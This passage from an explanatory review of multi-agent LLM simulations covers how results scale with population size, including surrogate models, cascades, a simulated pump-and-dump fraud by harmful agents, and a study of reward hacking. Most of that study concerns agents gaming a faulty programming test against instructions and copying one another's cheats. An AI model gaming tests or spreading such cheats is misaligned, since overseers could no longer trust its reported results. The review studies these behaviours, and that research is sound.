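The recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among independent agents did. This was true of all 13 models when the list was sorted by popularity, and of 12 when it wasn't. In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to people's independent tastes over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the LLM populations showed no such general trend. The comparison is loose because people listened to the music while the agents read lyrics. Models that reason before answering herded less, and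 GPT-5 came close to the human level.

Two differences would explain why luck fades in a large naming game but persists in the song experiment. A naming-game agent remembers only its last five meetings, while a recommendation stays in the count permanently. Also, a larger naming game has more agents making first choices, so their luck averages out, whereas agents added to the song experiment join the end of the queue and the first 30 stay the same.

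In a classic probability puzzle, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. After a million draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to have settled anywhere between none and all. Someone who watched only one urn could easily think its stable share was inevitable, and would need to see a second urn to discover the role of luck.

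Hashemi and colleagues ran several populations with visible counts, but all of them had 720 agents. They note that popularity might still correct itself over a longer run. If it does, a simulation of 720 agents exaggerates the lasting effect of early choices. Otherwise, even a simulation of a million agents needs to be repeated many times.

### More agents or more partners

A population can also grow while the number of others each agent interacts with stays the same. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), a study of social norms, varied the two separately. Twelve LLM agents play in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group, so each token an agent contributes earns 1.6 for the group but returns only 0.4 to the agent itself.

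Muralidharan and colleagues found that agents contributed more when the program asked them after each round what others typically give and what one ought to give. The researchers then enlarged the community from 12 agents to 16 and 20 while keeping the groups at four. The effect of asking barely changed, at 1.27 extra tokens with 12 agents, 1.27 with 16 and 1.32 with 20. The link between agents' expectations and their behaviour also stayed much the same.

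Changing group size made more difference. The researchers compared groups of three, four and six in a community of 12, and groups of four and eight in a community of 16. How closely agents' beliefs about typical contributions matched their own contributions depended on group size. But their views of what one *ought* to give matched their behaviour about equally well in groups of any size. Asking agents about their expectations raised contributions by 0.62 tokens less in groups of eight than in groups of four.

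Larger groups also played for higher stakes. Each agent's return stayed at 0.4 per token, so a group of eight earned 3.2 in total for every token, twice as much as a group of four. Keeping the total at 1.6 would have cut each agent's return to 0.2. Doubling the group size necessarily changes at least one of these figures, so part of the difference between group sizes may come from the incentives.

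The study suggests that the number of partners can matter even when the total number of agents does not, as on Schelling's boards. But 12 to 20 agents is a narrow range for detecting an effect of n. In the naming game, GPT-4o's choice between *White* and *African* was still uncertain with ten agents and almost certain with 100. A researcher who tried only 12, 16 and 20 agents could easily have missed the change.

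## Predicting a large population from what one agent sees and does

A researcher who can't run a million agents can instead study one agent closely and simulate the large population with surrogate agents fitted to its responses, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game. This avoids guessing how a population of fifty agents differs from one of a million, but it assumes that the measurements cover everything that will affect an agent's decisions in the large population.

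A naming-game agent's memory can take so few forms that the researchers could measure how the agent responds to each one. Most agents have far more varied inputs, so a surrogate model has to leave some of that information out. The resulting error may shrink, stay the same or grow as the number of agents increases.

### Twelve numbers for a household

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin tried this on EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model makes each household's monthly decisions. Itkin rebuilt the economy's markets, gave EconAgent's household prompts to DeepSeek, and fitted two formulas to the answers, one for whether a household works and one for how much it spends. These formulas, with six adjustable numbers each, replace the language model. Three thousand DeepSeek decisions cost 44 cents, and the simulation then runs on a laptop with any number of households.

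Itkin judged the surrogates by patterns not used to fit them. Itkin rejected one candidate, Okun's law (the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises), because any surrogate would reproduce it. Output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many households are working. The law shows up in EconAgent as a correlation of −0.918, and households that toss a coin each month to decide whether to work produce −0.998.

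The Phillips curve, a link between unemployment and wage inflation, is a better test because it depends on how households react to prices. EconAgent's published correlation is −0.619. With 100 surrogate households, Itkin got −0.73 and −0.66 from two prompts that asked DeepSeek to reason first, and −0.43 and +0.04 from two that didn't. The correlation also changed with the number of households. With one short prompt, it strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, as chance fluctuations averaged out.

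### One signal, many signals or only neighbours

These simulations still track every household. A further shortcut, from mean-field theory, is to apply the fitted rule once, to the average situation, and use the result for the whole population. Itkin argues that the shortcut's error depends mainly on what the agents see, and classifies simulations by that.

When all agents see the same signal, such as a national inflation rate, the error comes only from chance and falls as 1/√n. If each household works with probability 0.6 at the current inflation rate, the share working will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 60 percent when n is 100, and within half a point when n is 10,000.

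When each community sees a separate signal, some error remains however large n is. For example, ten communities might each have a news feed that makes the economy look slightly better or worse than it is. Everyone in a community is misled in the same direction, so adding members doesn't reduce this error. The feeds' errors partly cancel across communities, and forty communities would have half the error of ten. The forecast for a larger population therefore depends on whether the growth comes from new communities or from more members in existing ones.

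When agents see only their neighbours in a network, the prediction error depends on the network. Itkin illustrates this with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 LLM agents in which news of a Valentine's Day party spread by word of mouth to 13 of them. Itkin measured how readily DeepSeek passes on such an invitation, then simulated the town with different networks. The news reached about 7 agents when each had around four acquaintances, 11 when each had six, 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. Because Itkin didn't have the town's actual network, the simulation could only give a range that included 13, not predict that number.

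Knowing how many contacts each agent has may still not be enough to predict a large population. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) returned to two word pairs on which large Llama populations had failed to agree in the naming game. With *young* and *old*, populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but they could agree on networks where agents have nearly equal numbers of contacts. When the researchers kept each agent's number of contacts the same but removed its lasting neighbours, agreement disappeared again. Agreement must therefore have depended on the same neighbours influencing one another repeatedly, which a calculation for the average agent leaves out.

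The other pair, *more* and *less*, shows that a network's effect can depend on n. On one type of network, 10 percent of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement, but none of the larger runs did.

### Why a curved response leaves a permanent error

Suppose now that each agent misreads the signal slightly, independently of the others. These errors cancel in a large population if the agents' response to the signal is a straight line. For example, a household might work with probability 0.80 when it reads the signal correctly. If half the households read it slightly too low and work with probability 0.70, and the other half read it too high by the same amount and work with probability 0.90, the average is still 0.80.

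But a probability can't rise above 1, so responses tend to flatten out near the top. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.68 and 0.88 instead. Their average is 0.78, but the shortcut, which applies the rule to the average signal, still gives 0.80. The error is 0.02 for both a thousand households and a million, because adding households only brings the true average closer to 0.78.

In symbols, let A(g) be the response to a signal g, let g\* be the true signal and let δ be an agent's misreading, which averages zero and has variance σ². For small misreadings,

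A(g\* + δ) − A(g\*) ≈ A′(g\*)δ + ½A″(g\*)δ².

Averaged over many agents, the term with δ vanishes because high and low readings cancel. The term with δ² doesn't, because a square is never negative. It leaves a permanent error of

b ≈ ½A″(g\*)σ²,

where A″ measures the curvature and is zero for a straight line.

There is also an error from chance, of about √(v/n), where v is the variance of the agents' responses. Chance dominates in small populations. As n grows it shrinks, until it is no larger than b. This happens at

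n\* = v/b².

Beyond that size, extra agents hardly improve the forecast. In the example, the responses differ from 0.80 by −0.12 and +0.08, so b is −0.02, v is 0.01 and n\* is 25.

The example is invented, but Itkin found similar figures for DeepSeek's decisions about work. The response was strongly curved, with a permanent error of 0.018 and an n\* of about 29. For decisions about spending, the response was nearly a straight line and n\* was about 25,000. These sizes are rough. When Itkin measured the turning point for the work decision in simulated populations instead of calculating it, it was about 140.

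An error of 1.8 percentage points is acceptable for many purposes. It comes from averaging the signals before applying the rule, so a researcher who knows how agents misread the signal can avoid it by applying the rule to each agent's reading and then averaging the responses. If all agents read the same signal, the rule's curvature causes no such error.

Small errors matter more when they build up from step to step. If half of any error disappears by the next step, a new error of one percentage point at each step never adds up to more than two points. If errors instead grow by 20 percent per step, as they might near a tipping point, the total could reach 26 points after ten steps.

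### Two predictions that failed

To test the classification, Itkin pre-registered three predictions, writing them down before seeing the results, about how the error would change with n on new contact networks. All three held. In a second test, Itkin used populations of up to 3,200 agents that followed the rules fitted to DeepSeek. The agents received either one shared signal, a private misreading for each agent or a common misreading for each community.

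For spending, all five predictions held. The errors from shared signals and private misreadings fell as 1/√n. The error from community misreadings stayed constant as n grew, but fell as one over the square root of the number of communities. A correction that treats each community separately also reduced it.

Two of the five predictions for work failed. Private misreadings should have averaged out, but the error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. Going from 5 communities to 80 should have cut the error to a quarter, but only about halved it. Itkin later worked out that curvature was the cause. The formula accounts for both failures with no adjustable numbers. It gives a permanent error of 0.018 and a reduction by a factor of 2.0, compared with the measured factor of 1.93.

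Because that explanation came after the results, Itkin repeated the test on new data, using thirteen sets of answers from models made by five companies. The predictions about shared and community signals held for twelve of them. The exception was GPT-4o mini, for which the community correction helped less than Itkin had required. Private misreadings averaged out for some models but not others, in line with the curvature of each model's response. The value of n\* ranged from about 140 to about 100,000, so the size at which a forecast stops improving depends on the language model as well as on the design of the simulation.

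Itkin acknowledges saving each set of predictions together with its results, so the records can't prove that the predictions came first. Publishing two failures is at least a sign of good faith. A more serious limitation is that the populations in the second test consisted of fitted rules. The test shows when averaging works, but not whether live DeepSeek agents would keep following those rules once they started to influence one another.

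### Two contacts out of ten, twenty out of a hundred

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) compared forecasts with populations of live agents. They ran networks of 1,000 agents on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tracked how a post spread. They prompted the model to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. Each prompt included a post and how many of the accounts the agent follows supported it, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to share it. Two of the four posts were about restricting migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about the right to own a gun.

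A few randomly chosen agents share the post at the start. The program then asks every agent with at least one sharing contact whether to share, and asks again whenever more of that agent's contacts share. Sharing is final, and the run ends when a round produces no new sharers. Two of the networks were random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts but hubs had more, and the largest hub in any of the simulated networks had 155.

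The researchers also measured how a single agent responds, using 200 queries for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. Threshold models usually assume that agents respond either to the proportion of their contacts who have acted, as in Schelling's usual rule, or to the number, as in the version by Singh and colleagues. Mistral's agents followed neither rule. An agent's probability of sharing was at most 0.01 when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when the same proportion, 20 of 100, had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30 percent of them had, while one with 152 contacts needed only 8 to 12 percent.

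This is why a response measured at one number of contacts gives bad forecasts. Suppose a researcher has studied only agents with about 150 contacts and wants to predict whether an agent with four contacts will share a post when one of them does. Going by percentage, the forecast is that it will, because one in four is 25 percent, far more than the well-connected agents needed. Going by number, the forecast is that it won't, because the well-connected agents needed at least twelve sharers and this agent has only four contacts. Baumann and Starnini tried both methods. Forecasts based on percentage had every post spreading through every network from the smallest starting group, while those based on number had posts hardly spreading at all. The actual cascades were in between.

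Averaging the responses over all numbers of contacts improved the forecast, but it was still far off for the network with hubs. The calculation gave every number of contacts the same weight, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94 percent of the average even though they made up only 11 percent of that population. The "average" agent therefore shared almost as readily as a hub. The method predicted that a post would reach half the network from a starting group of 1 percent or less, but it took 4 to 13 percent.

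Weighting each response by the number of agents it applies to is fairer than this crude average. Across all posts and networks, it reduced the average error in the predicted reach from 14 percentage points to 9. But it made some forecasts worse, and no fixed correction can remove the remaining error, because the forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82, while the simple average gave 0.45. On the sparsest network, this post could reach most of the population from a starting group of about 2 percent, but the averaged forecast did not predict this.

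To repair the forecast, Baumann and Starnini used the response measured for each agent's own number of contacts. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 after its first contact does, 0.2 after the second and 0.4 after the third. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.43, so the chance that it shares is 0.57. The calculation starts with a value for the probability that any contact has shared and uses it to work out how likely agents with one, two, three or more contacts are to share. Those results give a new value for that probability, and the calculation repeats until the value stops changing.

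These forecasts closely matched the live populations, including how large the starting group had to be for a post to spread widely. The police post spread slightly earlier than predicted. The researchers say this close agreement is to be expected, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, all of which the measurements covered. Forecasts for agents with memories would need more measurements. In a separate experiment on attitudes, Itkin found that DeepSeek's earlier interactions together had almost half as much influence as the current one.

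The study also used only one model, one prompt and one population size. Its method could in principle forecast a much larger network, but the measurements require many queries. Covering up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. One full run on the network with hubs needs at most about 6,000, since the program asks each agent no more than once per contact. The measurements therefore took as many queries as 300 full runs.

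These measurements are still worth making if the researcher can reuse them for many runs or larger networks. But in networks of this type, the largest hub's number of contacts grows roughly with the square root of n, and the number of queries needed grows with the square of that number. With a million agents, the largest hub would have several thousand contacts, and measuring every case would take around two billion queries per post. The researcher would have to estimate most responses from a smaller set, and Baumann and Starnini say it is an open question whether LLM agents respond regularly enough for that.

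### Right about each agent, wrong about the group

A surrogate's inputs also include the exact wording of the prompt. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents on a circle each read where the others were, then chose to move forward, move back or stay. No one told them to gather. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered in all twelve runs when the prompt described the positions with six summary numbers, and in none when it listed how many agents were in each section of the circle. With the larger of the two step sizes, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the opposite.

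Ezaki and colleagues also fitted a surrogate for each of the three descriptions they used. All three surrogates did well on new arrangements the researchers constructed, but for two of them the training data did not adequately cover the arrangements that live populations reached. The third predicted that agents would stay put in some situations where GPT moved. After a revision, the third surrogate's average predictions for 44 new runs improved, though not for every outcome.

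A surrogate population's decisions create the situations it faces next, so one mistake can lead to others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. In most of their runs, 32 LLM agents discussed a maths problem or a political statement for eight rounds, with messages from "friendly" and "unfriendly" contacts. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts each agent's next opinion from its persona, the question and its contacts' opinions. On a score where coin tossing gets 50 percent, the formula reached 75 to 86 percent when given the real opinions from the previous round, and 61 to 77 percent when given only the opening opinions and used to generate the rest.

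The formula still got the overall mix of outcomes about right. Its predicted shares of groups that converged, stayed split or switched sides were off by three to five percentage points on average. It could not reliably predict the outcome for a particular group, but repeated runs of the same group often ended differently too.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these runs to test whether a surrogate that predicts individuals better also predicts the group better. Giving the surrogate the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved its predictions of individual opinions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. On new questions, this information also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion overall. When the networks were also new, the gain for the group was too uncertain to establish, although it became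 clearer once the surrogates had information about the questions and personas as well.

When Llama agents discussed politics on new networks, information about neighbours improved the predictions for individual agents but raised the error in the predicted average opinion from 0.42 to 0.53, on an opinion scale from −1 to 1. A surrogate that ignored the other agents had an error of only 0.17. Itkin picked this example because the contrast between individual and average accuracy was so clear, so it isn't typical.

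Such a reversal is possible because individual errors can cancel or add up. If a surrogate gets 10 percent of agents wrong, half in each direction, the average is still correct. If it gets 5 percent wrong, but always towards agreement, the average shifts, and the other agents respond to that shift in the next round.

Itkin then fixed the surrogates and comparisons before running a new test on 24 statements. In earlier tests, giving the surrogate past opinions had improved forecasts for Qwen and worsened them for Gemma. Neither effect was clear in the new test when forecasts started from the opening opinions. When the surrogate was first given three real rounds, past opinions reduced the squared error of forecasts for Qwen by about 12 percent.

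But a much simpler surrogate did better, which shows that a complicated surrogate can look good if it isn't compared with a simple one based on the same data. The simple surrogate used two numbers estimated from the same three rounds, the chance that an agent who agrees will agree next time and the chance that an agent who disagrees will change its mind. For Qwen, its squared error was 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for a network-based surrogate adjusted to those rounds.

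### What four population sizes can't settle

The September study also tested forecasts for populations of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents over three rounds. The error did not fall consistently as n grew. Itkin warns that none of the study's experiments can show whether the error shrinks as 1/√n or levels off at a permanent value. Itkin used the same amount of data to fit the surrogates at every n, so an error that seems to level off could just reflect a poor fit. In 9 of the 23 combinations of model and question that Itkin could fit, all the responses used for fitting were the same, so the different surrogates were identical.

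Even perfect measurements at four small sizes could leave the question open. In this invented example, one error has a permanent part of 0.02, while the other keeps falling towards zero:

| Agents (n) | Error with a permanent part | Error that keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 32 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| 128 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The first column of errors follows 0.02 + 0.4/√n, and the second is proportional to n^(−0.372). Up to 128 agents, the two never differ by more than about 0.002, far too little to detect in a handful of noisy runs. At a million agents, the first is ten times the second. But 10,000 agents would be enough to tell them apart, because the errors would already be 0.024 and 0.011.

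## How many harmful or cheating agents it takes as the population grows

Five harmful agents in a population of 100 make up 5 percent of it. In a population of a million, five agents make up 0.0005 percent, while 5 percent is 50,000 agents. The same finding from the small population could therefore mean very different things for the large one, depending on whether the number of harmful agents or their share stays fixed as the population grows.

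We can't tell how much damage harmful agents do from their number alone, because a larger population might dilute their influence or give them a bigger audience.

### A pump-and-dump scheme among 100 to 2,000 agents

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated financial market. The agents trade three assets for 30 days and exchange messages over a social network, where they have eight contacts on average. Each honest agent has its own portfolio and private information, and follows one of five trading styles. The harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme. They build up a holding of one asset, spend about ten days promoting it and then sell it to the agents they have persuaded.

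The researchers scored the severity of each day as

severity = min(q/0.55, max(d/0.21, L/0.85)),

where q measures how far the harmful messages have spread, d how distorted the price is, and L how hard it has become to trade without moving the price. The society has collapsed if severity reaches 1 on any day. Because of the minimum, the messages must spread widely *and* the market must be in trouble, but either kind of market trouble is enough. Zhang and colleagues chose the three cutoffs for the simulation and don't present them as thresholds for real markets.

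They ran twelve simulations for each combination of population size and harmful share, then estimated the share at which half the runs collapsed:

| Agents (n) | Harmful share at the boundary | Harmful agents at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 |

Larger societies were sturdier by the number of harmful agents needed, but more fragile by the share of the population those agents made up. About five would have been enough in every society if only the count mattered, and the largest society would have needed 94 if only the share mattered. The real figure was between the two.

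In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of harmful agents at 1, 3, 5, 8 or 12 and enlarged the society around them. In societies that did not collapse, the same group did only about an eighth as much damage when the population was ten times as large, but doubling the number of harmful agents roughly tripled the damage. If the society and its harmful minority both double, damage therefore rises by a factor of about 1.7. This fits with larger societies collapsing at a smaller share of harmful agents, though it exaggerates the trend. When the researchers used this relationship and the other five population sizes to predict the share at which a society of 2,000 agents would collapse, they got 1.1 percent, half the measured value.

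The researchers also varied how much trading the market could absorb, keeping this capacity fixed or letting it grow with √n or in proportion to n. A fixed group of harmful agents did less damage in larger societies under all three rules, and the damage fell at nearly the same rate in each.

### Why reach mattered more than conformity

Zhang and colleagues tested two changes to the honest agents in societies of 300 and 1,000 agents, making them follow what others told them more closely and giving them more contacts. Greater conformity made agents' actions depend much more on the messages they received, but it moved the boundary by only 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the boundary by 1.7 points, or roughly half.

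When the researchers stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond the first recipient, the chance of collapse stayed below one half at every share they tested. Showing agents prices from an undisturbed copy of the market made almost no difference, and judging collapse by the spread of messages alone gave the same boundaries. So although the simulation is about a market, its collapse boundary mostly describes how a message travels through a network. The boundary may also fall as n grows because of the network, which is of a type whose hubs usually get bigger as the population does. The study doesn't test this explanation.

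Language models have little to do with the result. Only five agents in the society of 100 and ten in the society of 2,000 used one, and the rest followed programmed rules. In runs without language models, the boundary fell from 4.75 percent at 100 agents to 3.0 percent at 1,000, compared with 5.0 and 3.0 percent in matching runs with the usual few language-model agents. A simulation in which agents follow only a threshold rule showed the same pattern. Its boundary fell from 1.5 percent at 100 agents to 0.2 percent at 2,000, while the number of agents this represents rose from 1.5 to 4.

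The share of harmful agents needed for a collapse depended heavily on the kind of fraud. A scheme built around promoters with many followers caused a collapse somewhere between 0.3 and 1 percent harmful agents, while one based on fake orders took 10 to 15 percent. A fourth scheme, in which agents trade with each other to make an asset look popular, never caused a collapse. Even with 12 percent harmful agents, its severity peaked at 0.083, a twelfth of what collapse requires. Each scheme has its own definition of collapse, so the percentages don't rank them by danger. But the fourth scheme shows that a population may have no tipping point near the shares a researcher tests.

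### Stretching the curve to a million agents

Finite-size scaling turns the table of boundaries into a formula. Zhang and colleagues fitted

boundary share = c × n^(−ν),

where c is a constant and ν is the exponent that describes how fast the share falls. If ν were 0, the share would be the same in every society, and if ν were 1, the count would be. Their six sizes gave ν = 0.222. At that value, a population ten times larger collapses at about 60 percent of the original share, which is six times as many harmful agents.

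The formula works well within the tested range. When used to predict the result at each size from the results at the other five, it was off by about 10 percent on average, compared with about 24 percent for assuming a constant share.

A million agents is 500 times the largest society. Since 500^(−0.222) is about 0.25, the boundary would fall from 2.2 percent to 0.55 percent, or 5,500 agents. The researchers also replaced the language model with five others, each tested at only two sizes, and got exponents from 0.273 to 0.325. The highest of these gives 0.29 percent. The table adds two more ways to read the same data:

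| Assumption | Share at n = 1,000,000 | Harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.325, the highest of the other models | 0.29% | 2,900 |
| ν = 0.222, fitted to all six sizes | 0.55% | 5,500 |
| ν = 0.176, fitted without the largest society | 0.89% | 8,900 |
| The share levels off at 2% | 2.0% | 20,000 |

These figures show how much the answer depends on the assumptions and are not forecasts. The last row uses an invented curve, 2% + 27%/√n, which fits the six measurements almost as well as the power law. The highest answer is seven times the lowest, and no measurement at 2,000 agents or fewer can rule out either.

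The boundaries for the two largest societies, 3.0 and 2.2 percent, are the least certain. Each is the highest share the researchers tested at that size, and six of the twelve runs at that share collapsed. If one fewer run had collapsed, the boundary would have been above the tested range.

The choice of curve determines whether growth alone can cause a population to fail. Suppose 1 percent of agents are harmful at every population size, which is below the boundary in all six societies. With ν = 0.222, the boundary drops to 1 percent at about 70,000 agents, and with ν = 0.325 at about 23,000. If the boundary levels off at 2 percent, it never drops that low.

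### Groups of four and groups of sixty-four

The harmful agents in *WolfSociety* are harmful from the start, but in practice people can choose how selfish to make their agents, and they may copy whatever seems to work best. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three language models write strategies for simple games, some for the good of the group and some for the player's own benefit, and then turn each strategy into a program. The programs play the games, so simulating a population of hundreds needs no further calls to a model.

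The simulation has 512 users, each with one such program as an assistant. The assistants play in groups of either 4 or 64. After each set of games, users tend to copy the model and the attitude, selfish or collective, of someone who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is measured on a scale from 0 percent, the worst total the players could earn, to 100 percent, the best.

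| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that luck protects cooperation in small groups. If half the users are collective, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of collective players. Such a group does well, and others copy its members. The chance that a group of 64 will be entirely collective is about one in 18 quintillion.

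Incentives also differ between the groups. In the first game, the program doubles every contribution and divides it equally. A player who gives up one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Players in the larger group therefore lose almost twice as much per unit contributed, which probably explains some of the drop in welfare.

The number of users was 512 throughout, so the comparison is about how many agents share a game, not how many exist. A million assistants that interact in groups of four may behave like those in the left-hand columns. If they all draw on one resource, such as an online service with limited capacity, even groups of 64 may be too small to show the problem.

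Large groups can do badly without any selfish agents. In the harvesting game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, they reached only half the possible welfare even when every player had a collective attitude.

### One planted cheater among 256 agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour directly from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Only 7 percent of the agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

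Vaid then built twelve networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On one problem, in networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds.

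The first figure is too high for the planted cheater to have caused most of the early cheats. Only six neighbours could see its cheat at first, and they made up 3 percent of the 191 agents that weren't planted. In a follow-up experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14 percent of the time, even though none of them had seen a cheat, which may explain the other early cases. If cheating can start this way, a larger network will have more agents that could start it, but still only one planted cheater. On a different problem, no agent copied the planted cheater in any round.

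Vaid ran the spreading experiment at only one population size, so it can't show how many cheaters a larger network would need. But the layout of the contacts gives some idea of how long spreading would take. In half of the designs, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, as on a grid. A cheat on this grid can reach at most 6 agents in the first round, 12 more in the second and 18 more in the third. In the other designs the links were random, and the same numbers are 6, 30 and 150. Even if every agent copied every cheat it saw, reaching everyone would take at least this many rounds:

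| Agents (n) | Grid | Random links |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 577 | 9 |

At 256 agents, the two layouts are hard to tell apart in a short experiment. Vaid found more cheating with random links, 34 percent against 26 percent, but tested too few networks to be confident of the difference. At a million agents, the layout could determine whether a cheat stays local for the whole life of a project.

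Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In a smaller experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When one honest teammate posted a warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may not hold in other settings.

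Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents pick up bad behavior from each other or already share a tendency toward it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that appeared to learn exploits from each other on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of them might have misbehaved without any contact with the others.

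### The chance that at least one agent misbehaves

Suppose each agent misbehaves with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one agent behaves is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance that at least one misbehaves is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability per agent (p) | At least one among 100 | At least one among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Practically certain |
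| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

A small test can easily miss behaviour that a large population is sure to show. If each agent had a 3 percent chance of misbehaving, all 100 agents in a test would still behave about one time in twenty. A test of 100 agents that finds no misbehaviour therefore can't firmly rule out a rate that would mean 30,000 misbehaving agents in a million.

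Some current agents cheat often enough for small tests to detect it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. If those rates applied to independent runs, 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one cheat, and 100 runs of Gemini 4 Neon would almost certainly include one.

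One misbehaving agent may be enough to leak a password, but a collapse like the one in *WolfSociety* takes many. For a collapse, it is more useful to compare the expected number of harmful agents, n × p, with the number at the boundary. With p at 1 in 10,000, a million agents would include about 100 harmful ones, far below the lowest extrapolation of 2,900. The formula also stops applying once agents can see each other misbehave, because p can change after the first case. In one of Vaid's experiments, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the probability of cheating from 44 to 96 percent for one model and from 9 to 86 percent for another.

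### When agents fail together

Correlation between agents makes it less likely that any of them misbehave on a given occasion, but far more likely that enough misbehave at once to cross a tipping point. Suppose each of a million agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on any occasion. If they are independent, about 100 misbehave on practically every occasion. If they are copies that always err together, all million misbehave on one occasion in 10,000 and none do on the others.

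Most real populations will be somewhere between these extremes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that get something right, and the same formula applies to the share that misbehave:

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two agents. When ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. With p at 1 percent and a million independent agents, the share that misbehave typically stays within 0.01 percentage points of 1 percent. If ρ is just 0.01, it typically varies by a full percentage point, as it would among 100 independent agents.

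Measured correlations can be much higher. In an experiment from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3 percent of missions. If their failures had been independent, the figure would have been 14.6 percent. Assuming both agents failed equally often, each failed on about 38 percent of missions, and when one failed, the other also failed about 95 percent of the time. The correlation also appeared when the agents never saw each other's output, so one agent's mistake can't simply have caused the other's.

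Using models from different companies reduced the correlation but didn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make the same mistakes more often when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. A population with several good models from different companies may therefore be less varied than it appears.

A researcher learns less from testing 100 agents when their behavior is correlated. If all 100 would react identically to a trigger, testing them in one situation amounts to testing one agent. The researcher would learn more by varying the situations than by adding copies.

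### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

The formula for rare events requires a value for p, but the rarest failures happen too seldom to estimate p by counting cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Observing ten cases of a one-in-a-billion event would take about ten billion attempts.

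Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model that refuses a dangerous request still has some small probability of complying, and that probability differs between requests. The chance of at least one failure among n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

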